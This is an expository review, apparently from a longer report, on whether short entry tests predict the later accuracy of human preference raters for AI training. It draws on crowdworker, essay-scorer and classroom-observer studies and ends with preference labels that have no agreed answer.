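None of these researchers studied preference raters, so what follows is inference. If the guidelines are fixed and the prompts stay similar, test scores should lose little of their predictive power once raters have learned the task, because the broad abilities it requires change slowly. Long records of crowdworkers also suggest this, since their accuracy barely changes over many tasks. Most of any decline should come in the first days or weeks, while raters are still learning the guidelines. Test scores could still become less predictive later if raters put in less effort after being hired, or if their standards slowly drift, as has happened among essay scorers.

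Gradual decay in validity would probably do less harm than using a short test. Suppose a ten-pair test has a validity of 0.20 in the first month and loses a tenth of what remains each month. Its average validity over three months is about 0.18. Hiring the top 30% of scorers would then prevent about 63 mistakes per rater in 5,000 labels, compared with 70 without decay. Lengthening the test to 50 pairs might double its validity. On a six-week contract, the decay would hardly be noticeable. But if the same rater stayed for a year, average validity would be about 0.12, and her old score would be a poor reason to give her the hardest work.

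New guidelines, harder prompts and stronger models can lower a test's validity suddenly, because each can amount to a new job. When Anthropic's newer models gave replies that were harder to tell apart, for example, skill at spotting an obviously bad answer must have become less useful. If skill at the new task correlated at 0.7 with skill at the old one, the ten-pair test's validity would drop at once from 0.20 to 0.14, about as much as it would lose in three months of the gradual decay above. The 0.7 is only an assumption, and a small edit to the instructions would presumably lower validity much less.

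Harder comparisons could also change the correlation without changing how raters rank. If two replies are so close that everyone is nearly guessing, all raters score near 50% and no test can predict much. But if the best raters can still see a difference when the others can't, the gap in accuracy widens and a good test becomes more useful.

A rater's record on the old task may not be a much better guide. Lin and Humphreys found that when science students moved to graduate school, grades from each of the four college years predicted their new grades about equally well, as if the simplex pattern had started again. They had expected the most recent college grades to predict best. For the law students, the pattern mostly continued through the change, even though law was a new subject for them, but a study of several other law schools did not find the same continuity. It is therefore hard to predict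 whether a change of task will make old results useless.

Murphy's theory gives another reason to test again at such moments, because a new task puts experienced raters back into a transition stage. Raters who no longer had to think hard about the old rubric would have to learn the new one, and differences in how quickly they learn would matter again. Ten pairs from the new task, judged after raters had practised with the new guidelines, would probably predict their performance over the next month better than ten pairs judged when they applied.

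## Crowdworkers: qualification experiments and long work records

Crowdwork platforms keep every answer a worker gives, and researchers can easily test some workers while hiring others untested. Few employers can do either. Researchers have studied, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whether an entry test improves labels and whether workers who start well continue to do good work for months.

### Tested and untested workers

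For *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Morinaga, Saito and colleagues hired workers to label pictures of cattle from farm cameras. In the easy task, workers said whether they could see a balloon-like membrane, a sign of calving, behind a cow. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of the animals in view. The easy task's entry test had ten images and a pass mark of eight, and the hard task's had seven images and a pass mark of five. Some workers took the entry test for one task and then did the other task.

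| Workers | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | 91.3% (194 workers) | 64.5% (40) |
| Held the "Masters" badge | 94.4% (24) | 52.8% (26) |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% (26) | 71.7% (17) |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% (16) | 76.1% (19) |

These figures compare the researchers' own labels with labels pooled from three workers per image, so they don't show how accurate any one worker was.

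Workers who had passed either test did better than untested workers on both tasks. On the hard task, those who had passed the easy test still did about seven points better than untested workers. On the easy task, those who had passed the hard test did better than those who had passed the easy one. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests partly measured how diligently people work, whatever the task. Luck may also have played a part, because a worker who guessed had a 5.5% chance of passing the easy test, which had yes-or-no questions, but only about a 0.5% chance of passing the hard one, which had five options per image. An entry test that has raters pick the better of two answers is as easy to guess as the easy test was.

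Badge holders did well on the easy task but worst of all on the hard one. They scored 52.8% on the hard task, not far above the 43% someone would have scored by giving the most common answer for every image. This fits the experience of Li's team at Meta, which dropped the badge requirement.

The tested groups were small, and the researchers' significance tests counted images rather than people, so a few unusually good or careless workers could have shifted a group's result. Practice may also explain some of the gain, because each group had to supply about 6,000 labels for the easy task, roughly 31 per untested worker but 375 per worker who had passed the hard test. People willing to take a test may also be more careful than people who aren't, whatever they score.

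Tanushree Mitra, C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert (2015) compared screening with training and bonuses. Adam summarises their experiment in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, for a university course. Workers did four tasks that required some judgement, such as rating the sentiment of tweets. Some first took a reading comprehension test. Others studied worked examples and had to label a few items correctly before they could start. A bonus doubled workers' pay when they matched the majority. Combining screening, training and the bonus gave the best results on the first two tasks, and the bonus contributed least.

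On those two tasks, nearly every intervention did significantly better than both unscreened workers who were offered the bonus and workers who met the platform's usual filter of 95% approval and 100 completed tasks. But both of these comparison groups did worse than unscreened workers with no bonus, so the gain over hiring with no screening or bonus was presumably smaller. The usual filter's poor results are another reason to doubt approval rates. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), which examined two language tasks, concludes that researchers can reduce the burden of such requirements on workers and still collect high-quality data.

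### Screening people who judge summaries

Workers in *A Needle in a Haystack* judged the quality of text, which is more like preference rating. In the first stage, 200 workers answered yes-or-no questions about three summaries, covering qualities such as coherence and faithfulness to the article. To pass, they had to get through an attention check and make no more than one mistake, and 26 did. In the second stage, these 26 could score 40 more summaries, which took about an hour. The 12 who finished all passed, regardless of how good their scores were, so this stage mainly tested whether people would keep going.

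Eight of the 12 then completed a longer task comparing summaries with a reference text. Their agreement with one another was 0.534, versus 0.080 among 276 untested workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the gap. The untested workers had done only about two sets of summaries each, but their agreement barely changed when the researchers kept only those who had done at least three and taken long enough to read them.

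The screened workers' accuracy is much less certain. On 50 questions, their typical scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65), so their judgement could be anywhere from seriously wrong to good.

The researchers also recorded who had a perfect score in the first stage and who had made one mistake, so we can roughly check whether the higher scorers among those who passed also did better in the second stage. Agreement in that stage was 0.443 among the four perfect scorers and 0.358 among the eight others. We would expect this difference if the test were useful, but the groups are small. One of the eight evidently judged summaries well enough to pass the test and then stopped trying, submitting scores faster than most people could have read the articles. Removing this person raised overall agreement from 0.396 to 0.454.

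### A test with 80% accuracy

*Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) makes a much stronger claim. It reports that two one-minute tests correctly classified 16 of 20 annotators (80%) as reliable or unreliable at a later task. In the tests, annotators turned a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen, then the pitch of a tone. In the later task, they used the wheel to record how engaging 30 clips of video games seemed.

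Ten of the 20 participants were staff or students at the researchers' university, and the other ten were crowdworkers, all of whom were unreliable on both the tests and the task. Assuming that everyone in the university group was reliable and that no crowdworker was would have correctly classified 19 of the 20. Within the university group, the tests correctly classified six people, while assuming that everyone was reliable would have correctly classified nine. The pilot is therefore no evidence that the tests can tell good annotators from bad ones with similar backgrounds.

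### Image labellers over several months

None of these experiments followed workers for long. Adam infers from Mitra's results that a client need only screen or train someone once to get good data for as long as that person works on the task, but a short experiment can't show this. The best evidence on whether quality lasts comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, in which Kenji Hata and three colleagues at Stanford University analysed about nine million answers.

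The answers came from three tasks. Over nine months, 2,674 workers wrote short descriptions of parts of images. Over three months, 2,179 workers wrote questions about images and answered them, and 3,913 workers checked whether those questions and answers fitted the image. All had approval rates of at least 95%. Hata's team focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which was five to seven hours of work. The busiest 1% of describers worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days on average.

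| Task | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at the start (standard deviation) | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% (12.1) | 96.6% (9.1) | 3.3 points |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% (6.3) | 87.5% (6.0) | 3.1 points |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% (3.6) | 89.0% (4.0) | 3.1 points |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but the standard deviations matter more for an entry test because they show whether the gap between better and worse workers lasted. The spread was almost unchanged among question writers and grew slightly among checkers, so there is little sign that weak workers caught up. It narrowed among describers, but when nearly everyone scores close to 100%, a few people who started badly can produce that result.

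Workers also got faster. Checkers took 4.5 seconds per item at first and less than 3.4 seconds later, without becoming less accurate.

Measuring accuracy did not reveal one kind of decline. About 7% of describers and 2% of question writers came to rely on stock phrases that would be true of almost any image, so their work was correct but not very useful. A preference rater might similarly always choose the longer answer, which may be right often enough for the habit to go unnoticed.

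### Higher pass marks and the workers who stayed

Hata's team tested whether these workers were steady because they had learned how much effort the client required. In the experiment, 1,134 workers checked descriptions of images. Each batch of 58 descriptions included three check items, and a worker's rating was the share of the last 30 check items they had got right. The researchers randomly assigned each worker a pass mark of 96% or 70%. Workers below the mark usually had their work rejected. Some workers could see their rating, while others learned only whether the client had accepted their work.

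The pass mark had little effect on accuracy. Among workers who could see their rating, average accuracy was 95.2% with the high mark and 93.6% with the low one. Among those who couldn't, it was 94.2% with the high mark and 93.3% with the low one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The pass mark strongly affected who stayed. Among workers who could see their rating, 200 of the 267 who faced the high mark stopped once their rating dropped below 96%. Nearly all of the 300 who faced the low mark kept working even if their rating fell below 70%, and many recovered to above 96%.

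A 96% threshold on 30 items allows only one mistake. A worker who is right 95% of the time would make at least two mistakes in about 45% of such sets, so the threshold probably drove away many good but unlucky workers. For a developer, this suggests that choosing people well matters more than threatening to reject their work. But these questions were easy, and most people could answer them correctly with little extra effort. Workers may respond differently when a careful answer takes five minutes and a careless one takes 20 seconds.

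### Predicting the last tenth of the work

Hata's team then predicted question writers' accuracy in the last tenth of their work. Guessing the group average for everyone gave an average error of 6.9 points. Using each worker's accuracy on the first five tasks reduced the error to 3.4 points.

The five tasks contained 70 question–answer pairs, so luck affected the result far less than it would on a ten-pair test. Even if each worker's true accuracy never changed, with accuracy near 88%, luck in the first 70 pairs and in the last tenth would produce an average error of about 3.4 points, the same as the researchers found. With ten pairs, the error would be about 8 points, and the company would have done better to guess the average for everybody.

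Luck can't be the whole explanation, however. When the researchers averaged a worker's first 200 tasks, the error fell only to 3.0 points, whereas luck alone should have left less than 2, so some workers' accuracy must have changed. A model that allowed for a learning curve in the early tasks had an error of 1.4 points after 200 tasks, but this figure is too low. For workers who did only 200 tasks, the first 200 include the last tenth, so the model's input already contained the results it was predicting.

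The 6.9-point error for guessing the average is also surprisingly high. The average distance from a group's mean can't exceed the standard deviation, which was 6.0 points among the 128 question writers at the end of their work. The workers in the prediction sample may have varied more than the rest. If they didn't, guessing the average would have produced an error of about 4.8 points, and the first five tasks would have reduced the error by about 30% rather than by half.

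The lower figure implies a correlation of about 0.7 between early and final accuracy, and the higher figure implies nearly 0.9. Both are well above the 0.2 to 0.4 that hiring research suggests for an entry test.

The difference is not surprising, because the first five tasks were part of the job. Workers did them for pay, under the same conditions as the rest, and had no reason to try unusually hard. In this respect the tasks resemble OpenAI's paid trials more than a test applicants take before being hired.

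Hata's team also limited the analysis to people who completed at least 200 tasks, probably about 70 of the 128 question writers. This excludes anyone who got bored or discouraged and left earlier, and a company can't know on the first day which of its new raters will stay. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with preference labels.

### Workers whose accuracy changes

A worker's accuracy can vary widely within a day even if her average is steady over months. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, built a model that uses a worker's recent record to predict whether her next label will be correct. It did better than the usual assumption that a worker is equally likely to be right on every item. This is consistent with Hata's result, because a worker who has just made three mistakes may be tired and likely to make a fourth, yet still be as accurate this month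 as last month. A company could use predictions about her next label to decide when to stop sending her work that day, and predictions about her long-term accuracy to decide whether to hire her.

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a recent check on Hata's findings. It models the chance that an answer will differ from the majority's, using records from a professional annotation platform. On that platform, 94 people answered more than a million questions about street images in January 2023, and 18 people answered about 176,000 in July 2024.

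In the larger dataset, this chance fell during roughly the first hour and a half of continuous work, then rose, and passed its starting level after a little over three hours. But including working time improved the model's predictions by only 0.009, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including the person's identity added another 0.072, and including the image added 0.138. In the smaller dataset, working time had no clear effect once the model accounted for the person and the image. As in Hata's data, differences between people mattered more than fatigue. The records cover only six days and two days, though, so they can't show whether those differences last for months.

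Some workers' accuracy does change sharply. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a crowdworker who labelled about 120 images almost perfectly, then became abruptly less accurate on the remaining 80. This person would have passed nearly any entry test. The researchers picked the example because it showed a clear change, so it doesn't indicate how common such workers are.

There is evidence that whole groups decline on tasks that need more judgement than naming what is in a picture. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), crowdworkers judged whether statements were true, and quality fell in later batches as they spent less time on each statement and ran fewer searches for evidence. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators at a university agreed less about the sentiment of tweets in later batches, when deadlines and exams led them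 to spread the work over several weeks, though lower agreement doesn't prove lower accuracy. Preference rating is probably more like these tasks than like labelling pictures.

### Repeating one's own judgements

When no answer key exists, researchers can check whether raters are consistent by asking them to judge the same item twice. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this especially for subjective tasks, because a rater can be consistent even when others disagree with her.

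In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own past conversations. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. They did so in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

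The formula that links two raters' agreement to their accuracy also applies to one rater who judges the same pairs twice. If she agrees with herself 68% of the time, she picks her usual answer about 80% of the time. Even if her usual answer were always correct, only about 80% of her labels on such pairs would be.

This kind of inconsistency limits a rater's accuracy, but it doesn't make her entry score outdated. She may be just as torn between two answers on her first day as on her ninetieth. To show that her standards had changed, researchers would need to find that her labels had shifted in a consistent direction, or that she agreed with her own earlier labels less after longer gaps.

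*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in which two annotators judged contrasting phrases in research papers, shows signs of such movement. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The annotators labelled the phrases in two batches on different days. The second annotator called 5.6% of phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with a flat rate within each batch. Something seems to have shifted between sittings, though the first annotator showed no similar jump.

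Annotators can also move closer to each other in how they score. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-scored texts, many of which they had originally disagreed on. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's new scores did with their own old ones. A company that compared each annotator only with their own earlier scores would have judged both unreliable, when they may have settled on a shared standard.

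How much people's answers change when they repeat a task depends on what they have to decide. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, then repeat the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but often named the functions differently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were. After a delay, they repeated 16 of 24 overall ratings exactly and came within one point on the rest. A one-point change is small on a five-point similarity scale, but on a preference scale it can turn a slight preference into a tie.

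Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her labels would be consistent even if the developer wanted to know which answers were practical or kind.

### From image questions to preference labels

Hata's answer key was the majority vote of three workers. For simple questions about images, this vote matched the researchers' own judgement on 98.2% of 1,000 items, and a new vote six months later matched the old one 99.3% of the time. But on OpenAI's summarisation project, the majority of three labelers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time. A study that scored preference raters against a majority vote could therefore find their work very steady even if they kept making the same mistakes as their colleagues.

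Luck also matters more in preference rating, because raters are right less often. In the earlier example pool, average accuracy was 75% with a standard deviation of 6 points. A company that predicted 75% for every rater would be wrong by about 5.2 points on average, measured on a later sample of 280 labels. If it based its predictions on each rater's first 70 labels, adjusted for reliability, the error would fall to about 3.7 points. With only the first ten labels, it would be about 4.8. These figures assume that raters don't change, so they are the best a company could expect from a pool like this.

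Finally, Hata's workers did their tasks before chatbots could do the work for them. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, compared with 0.03 for screened workers. If a rater passed an entry test unaided and later handed the job to a model, her labels might become more accurate, but her early record would no longer describe what was producing them.

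## Essay scorers and classroom observers

Exam companies have a trusted answer key for work that calls for judgement, which crowdwork studies usually lack. They hire large numbers of people to score students' essays, and experts score some of the essays first so that the company can use them as check items. Some research projects do the same with people who watch lessons and score the teaching.

Essay scorers and classroom observers are the closest professional counterpart to preference raters. They judge open-ended work against a rubric, and careful people can disagree about the result. Applicants also have to pass an entry test, usually called certification, by scoring essays or lessons that experts have already scored. On a six-point scale, applicants typically must match the expert score exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and be off by more than a point on no more than two. Many exam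 programmes then require a shorter test, known as calibration, before every shift.

An essay scorer places one essay on a fixed scale, while a preference rater compares two answers. Scorers also get more training and supervision, which probably makes them more alike and so harder for a test to tell apart. In *Rater Certification Tests* (2019), Attali argues that certification tests for scorers are likely to have fairly low reliability, and presents data that support this.

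### Forty-five essay raters

The closest substitute for the missing study of preference raters comes from ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters score 75 essays as a test, then 100 more as they would on the job. All the essays answered one retired GRE question and had correct scores set in advance, so she could compare each rater's accuracy on the test with their accuracy afterwards.

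Raters who did better on the test were more accurate afterwards. The correlation was stronger for longer tests, as statistical theory predicts, but Ricker-Pedley considered it reasonable even for a test of ten essays. The ten-essay test gave the same pass-or-fail result as the full 75-essay test for 87% of raters, or about 39 of the 45.

The 87% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because if nine raters in ten passed the long test, a company that passed everyone would agree with it 90% of the time. The short test's ten essays also seem to have come from the long test's 75, so a lucky score on them would have raised a rater's result on both tests. The figure only compares the two tests, so it doesn't show how often the short test picked the people who later scored essays well.

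Ricker-Pedley also tried a stricter rule that failed anyone who gave a discrepant score, meaning one far from the correct score. Under this rule, test results correlated better with later accuracy, but short tests agreed much less with the long one. The agreement may have dropped because raters are much more likely to fail a long test under this rule. A rater who gives a discrepant score on 2% of essays has an 82% chance of getting through ten essays without one, but only a 22% chance of getting through 75.

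The later scoring followed soon after the test, used the same essay question and did not affect any student's result. Ricker-Pedley called for research under less controlled conditions. Her study is good evidence that a test can measure a skill that raters then use, but it provides little evidence about whether this still holds three months later.

### Novices who passed a 20-essay test

Another experiment, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, tested people with no substantial experience scoring essays. Forty-eight workers scored 20 essays from a college-level exam and saw the correct score after each one. They earned three points for an exact match and one point for a score off by one. The 20 essays served as both training and test, and took 32 minutes on average.

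Eighteen workers reached the pass mark of 38 points out of 60. Fourteen of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback, and their scores typically correlated with the correct scores at 0.77, compared with 0.88 for 16 experienced raters. This comparison favours the experienced raters, because the correct score for each essay was the average of their own scores. Both groups' scores predicted the same students' performance on a different essay about equally well. The novices' scores also depended less on essay length, even though length is a shortcut for raters who don't want to read closely.

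Among the 14 novices, test scores correlated with later performance at 0.73. That is far above what hiring research suggests for a rater test, and the group had already lost more than 60% of its applicants. With 14 people, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.91.

There are also reasons to expect a high figure here. The 48 workers ranged from 19 points to 48, and a score on a six-point scale gives more information about a rater than a choice between two answers does. All the essays were on the same question, and everyone finished within 30 hours of the test. Nobody who failed was asked to continue, so we can't tell from the experiment how much worse they would have been.

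### A test followed by live scoring

The best evidence from ordinary working conditions comes from Measurement Incorporated, an American company that scores school exams. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) analysed the work of 1,329 raters who scored short written answers in English exams in spring 2017. To qualify, raters had to score at least seven of ten answers correctly in one of two sets. Scores ran from 0 to 2, and raters who were two points off on any answer failed that set.

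About 5% of the answers they then scored were hidden check items, which gave Palermo 644,670 scores to compare with the experts' scores. The average rater was wrong by one point on about one answer in seven. On average, a check came 16 days after the rater started work on that question, so the study covers weeks of work.

Qualifying results predicted later accuracy, but only slightly. The average error was about 0.16 points, and raters who had got one more answer right out of ten were, on average, less than 0.01 points closer to the experts' scores. A serious mistake predicted later error better. Raters who had been two points off on a qualifying answer, and had then passed on the other set, had an average error about 0.02 points (about 12%) larger than similar raters who hadn't made such a mistake.

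An AI company could record the same thing in its own test. A simple count of correct choices doesn't distinguish between choosing the worse of two close answers, which may be bad luck, and choosing a plainly wrong one, which suggests that the applicant didn't check or didn't understand the instructions.

Palermo found no effect of scoring experience, postgraduate education or current work as a teacher, so general credentials don't look like a good substitute for a test. However, everyone in the study had at least a four-year degree. A law degree may still matter for judging legal briefs, which takes more specialist knowledge than judging a schoolchild's paragraph.

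The data probably include scores from raters whom the company later dismissed for poor work, a strength that most employers' records lack. The data don't include anyone who failed to qualify.

Palermo concluded that companies would gain more from improving how they score difficult answers than from choosing raters more carefully. Differences between raters accounted for 3% of the variation in error, while differences between the answers accounted for 22%. Answers were harder to score, for example, when raters used a general writing rubric instead of one written for the question. Preference raters often work from general instructions too.

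### Classroom videos

The strongest case against entry tests comes from research on people who score lessons. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* (White and Ronfeldt, 2024) used data from the Measures of Effective Teaching project, in which current and former teachers scored videos of American classrooms. Depending on the rubric, 56% to 83% of candidates passed certification within two attempts. Such certification tests usually contain only four or five videos.

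White and Ronfeldt measured error as the squared difference between a rater's score and the experts' score, averaged across the parts of the rubric. They then asked where the variation in error came from. Suppose an observer scores a lesson a full point too high. She may be a poor observer who often makes errors that large. The lesson may be hard for everybody to score. She may misjudge that lesson in particular, and would make the same mistake if she scored it again. Or she may have made a mistake that she wouldn't repeat.

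The data could separate these explanations because many raters scored the same videos, and some scored the same video more than once. In the calibration data, repeat viewings were 17 days apart on average.

White and Ronfeldt found that differences in raters' usual level of error explained less than 10% of the variation in error. For most rubrics and data sets, more than half of the variation was inconsistent from one occasion to the next. The difficulty of the lesson probably explained another 5% to 15%, after allowing for one strange video that everyone scored inaccurately. Raters share the errors caused by a difficult lesson, so measuring their agreement doesn't reveal those errors.

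The errors were also large. On average, raters missed the correct score by about as much as a typical lesson differed from the average one. An average lesson could easily be scored as if it were at the 16th or 84th percentile.

White and Ronfeldt conclude that certification can't serve as a gatekeeper because many people who can't score accurately still pass. A few videos are too few to measure a rater's accuracy reliably, the pass marks are low, and candidates can try again. Simulations of the tests used in the project support the point about pass marks. On one common rubric, someone who could score half the items properly and guessed at random on the rest had a 96% chance of passing. If the test used typical lessons, a candidate who could properly score just 20% of the items and gave the most common score for the rest would pass between 86% and 100% of the time on the three rubrics simulated.

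There is little direct evidence on whether certification results last. White and Ronfeldt found only one study, which reported that a sizeable minority of raters got unstable results from one year to the next. That study measured how lenient the raters were, not how accurate they were.

White and Ronfeldt also estimate that it often takes more than 20 videos to establish that a rater can tell better teaching from worse. That number is probably too high, because they treat a rater's average error over several videos as if it varied as much as the error on a single video. The usual calculation divides the variance of single-video errors by the number of videos, and a handful of videos would then meet their standard of precision. Their doubts about whether raters can be told apart don't depend on this calculation and matter more for an entry test.

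### Why the results differ

An entry test could predict the quality of a rater's work even if raters account for only 3% or 10% of the variation in error, because these percentages describe single judgements and a company cares about thousands. In Palermo's data, the average error was about 0.10 points for a rater one standard deviation better than average and about 0.23 for a rater one standard deviation worse. White and Ronfeldt likewise warn that a small percentage doesn't mean raters are all equally good.

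The same is true of the earlier example pool of preference raters. Their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and these differences between raters account for only about 2% of the variation in whether a single label is right. Yet raters who passed a ten-pair test made about 200 fewer mistakes in 5,000 labels. The table applies the earlier reliability formula to all three groups.

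| Items judged | Variation due to raters | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs (example pool) | 2% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Short exam answers | 3% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Lessons (upper limit) | 10% | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The reliabilities would be slightly higher if every applicant judged the same items, because nobody would then get an easier set. Even so, five lessons or ten exam answers are too few to rank applicants with any confidence. Ricker-Pedley's test was much longer, at 75 essays, and this difference in length explains much of the apparent conflict between the essay and classroom studies.

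Adding items to an entry test takes more of applicants' time when the items are lessons rather than essays. The Mechanical Turk workers scored 20 essays in about half an hour, while 20 classroom videos of 15 minutes each would take at least five hours. Preference pairs fall somewhere in between. A company could reasonably ask applicants to judge 50 short answers, but not 50 pairs of long research reports.

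The studies also set different standards. Ricker-Pedley asked whether people who do better on the test also tend to score better, and a modest correlation is enough to show that. White and Ronfeldt asked whether a test can establish that a particular person scores accurately, which is much harder. A company can use a test that meets only the first standard to improve its workforce on average, but it shouldn't assume that everyone who passes is accurate and stop checking their work.

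How well an entry test predicts label quality also depends on how much applicants differ. The Mechanical Turk experiment was open to anyone, while the classroom raters had all been teachers and had completed the same training.

Classroom raters might also seem similar because certification had already removed the worst of them. White and Ronfeldt argue that the remaining raters should then have made much smaller errors. Their argument doesn't rule out this explanation, since a rubric that is hard for everyone would produce large errors even among the best raters.

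If differences between raters initially made up 30% of the variation and accuracy followed a bell curve, using a five-video test to remove the bottom 30% of candidates would reduce that share only to about 22%. A test that short is too noisy to make a varied group uniform. It could do more if the applicants included a few very inaccurate raters, because even a noisy test tends to catch them.

Test length doesn't fully explain Palermo's results. With a reliability of 0.23, one more correct answer out of ten should be associated with about 0.02 points less error later, but the estimated difference was less than half that. Palermo's separate measure of two-point mistakes may have captured some of the test's information. The qualifying answers may also have been clearer than the ones raters saw at work, as the sample pairs in AI companies' tests often are.

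### Drift and repeat tests

The result of a test taken once can also go out of date. Exam companies worry about rater drift, a change over time in how a rater applies the same instructions, and calibration is supposed to control it.

Experienced raters at ETS may not need to calibrate every day. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) had 46 of them score up to 630 essays each. Calibrating on the first day influenced their scoring for at least three days, and the researchers concluded that calibrating less often was unlikely to reduce accuracy. The result may depend on the type of essay question, and the mix of good and bad essays differed slightly from what raters see in live work. Three days of scoring also can't show whether the effect would last three months.

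Raters' accuracy may suffer more from time away than from time spent scoring. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that GRE raters became less accurate in live scoring as the gap between sessions grew, and discussed the decline in terms of forgetting. This matters for preference raters, who often work when it suits them. A rater who passed a test in March and has worked every week since may be a safer choice in June than one who passed in May and then took a month off.

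In *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, Choi and Wolfe (2020) found that new essay raters became more accurate with experience on average, though accuracy changed quite differently for some raters than for others. Palermo found no average change over time in a workforce that included many experienced raters, but there too some raters improved while others got worse.

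Choi and Wolfe also provide some of the best evidence that a short repeat test can screen raters effectively. Extra training raised raters' accuracy on calibration essays by about 6%, but it made less difference to their accuracy on the check essays they met during scoring. The researchers attributed this gap to calibration screening raters successfully. Presumably the test kept raters out when they were scoring badly, so those who passed were already scoring fairly well and training had less to improve.

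This is hard to reconcile with White and Ronfeldt's doubts unless calibration tests measure something besides a rater's lasting skill, which they might. Palermo found that individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. A calibration test taken on the morning of scoring can catch a tired or distracted rater, which an entry test taken months earlier can't do. This daily variation may account for part of the error that White and Ronfeldt class as inconsistent.

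The longest record of drift comes from *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (2015), in which Jodi Casabianca, J.R. Lockwood and Daniel McCaffrey studied nearly two years of scores for middle-school lessons. Raters' severity (how high or low they tended to score) changed most in their first days of work and kept changing throughout, and the differences between raters grew. But these trends added only modest variation to the scores compared with raters' errors on particular lessons.

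Drift in severity should matter less for preference labels, because a rater who becomes harsher towards both answers in a pair will still choose the same one. Her labels will change only if she starts to weigh the qualities of an answer differently, for example by caring more about tone and less about whether the facts are right. A company could check for this by giving her pairs in which the friendlier answer contains an error and seeing whether she chooses it more often over time. It can't detect the change by tracking how high her scores are.

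## When preference labels have no agreed answer

AI companies can't write an answer key for many preference labels. If one rater prefers a short answer and another prefers a detailed one, neither has made a mistake, but an entry test with one right answer per pair of responses will mark one of them wrong. So whether the test measures accuracy depends on the kind of judgement each pair requires.

### Three kinds of judgement

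Some judgements have a checkable answer. If a user asks for a program that sorts a list of dates and one of the two programs offered crashes, an accurate label favours the one that works, and anyone can settle a dispute by running both. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute for checking, because they can all miss the same errors. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that a model's assertiveness skews how many factual errors people see in its answers.

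Other judgements depend on written guidelines. A company might require its model to tell parents to confirm a child's drug dose with a pharmacist. If only one answer includes this warning, the accurate label favours that answer, even if the rater finds the warning fussy. Trained raters can do this kind of work well. For *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team scored AI answers after training on detailed guidelines. On a sample of 210 answers, their accuracy, measured against a more expert team, averaged 91% and exceeded 84% on every quality they scored.

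Reasonable people differ on the remaining judgements. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. A single rater's label can be "accurate" only in the sense that she read both answers and reported her real preference. A dataset's labels can also be accurate in the sense that they reflect the preferences of the people who will use the model. If 60% of users would choose the short answer, raters who split 60/40 in its favour represent those users better than raters who choose it unanimously.

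One pair can call for more than one kind of judgement. For example, the long necklace answer might contain a false claim about silver. A company can also turn a matter of taste into one of rules by adding a word limit to its guidelines. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests fact-checking and expert labels where raters fall for fluent wrong answers, and more specific guidelines where helpfulness conflicts with safety.

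### How a test can select for taste

Suppose 1,000 people apply to be raters. Half of them always prefer the shorter of two good answers, and half always prefer the longer. On pairs with a checkable answer, every applicant is right 82% of the time. The researchers, who like short answers, write a ten-pair test in which eight pairs have a checkable answer and two differ only in length. Applicants need at least eight right to pass.

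Applicants who like short answers match the researchers on both length pairs, so they pass if they also match on at least six of the other eight pairs. About 420 of them (84%) do. Applicants who like long answers miss both length pairs, so they have to match on all eight of the others, and about 102 of them (20%) pass.

| | All applicants | Raters hired |
|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer short answers | 50% | 80% |
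| Agreement with the researchers on length | 50% | 80% |
| Agreement between two raters on length | 50% | 68% |
| Accuracy on checkable pairs | 82% | 82% |

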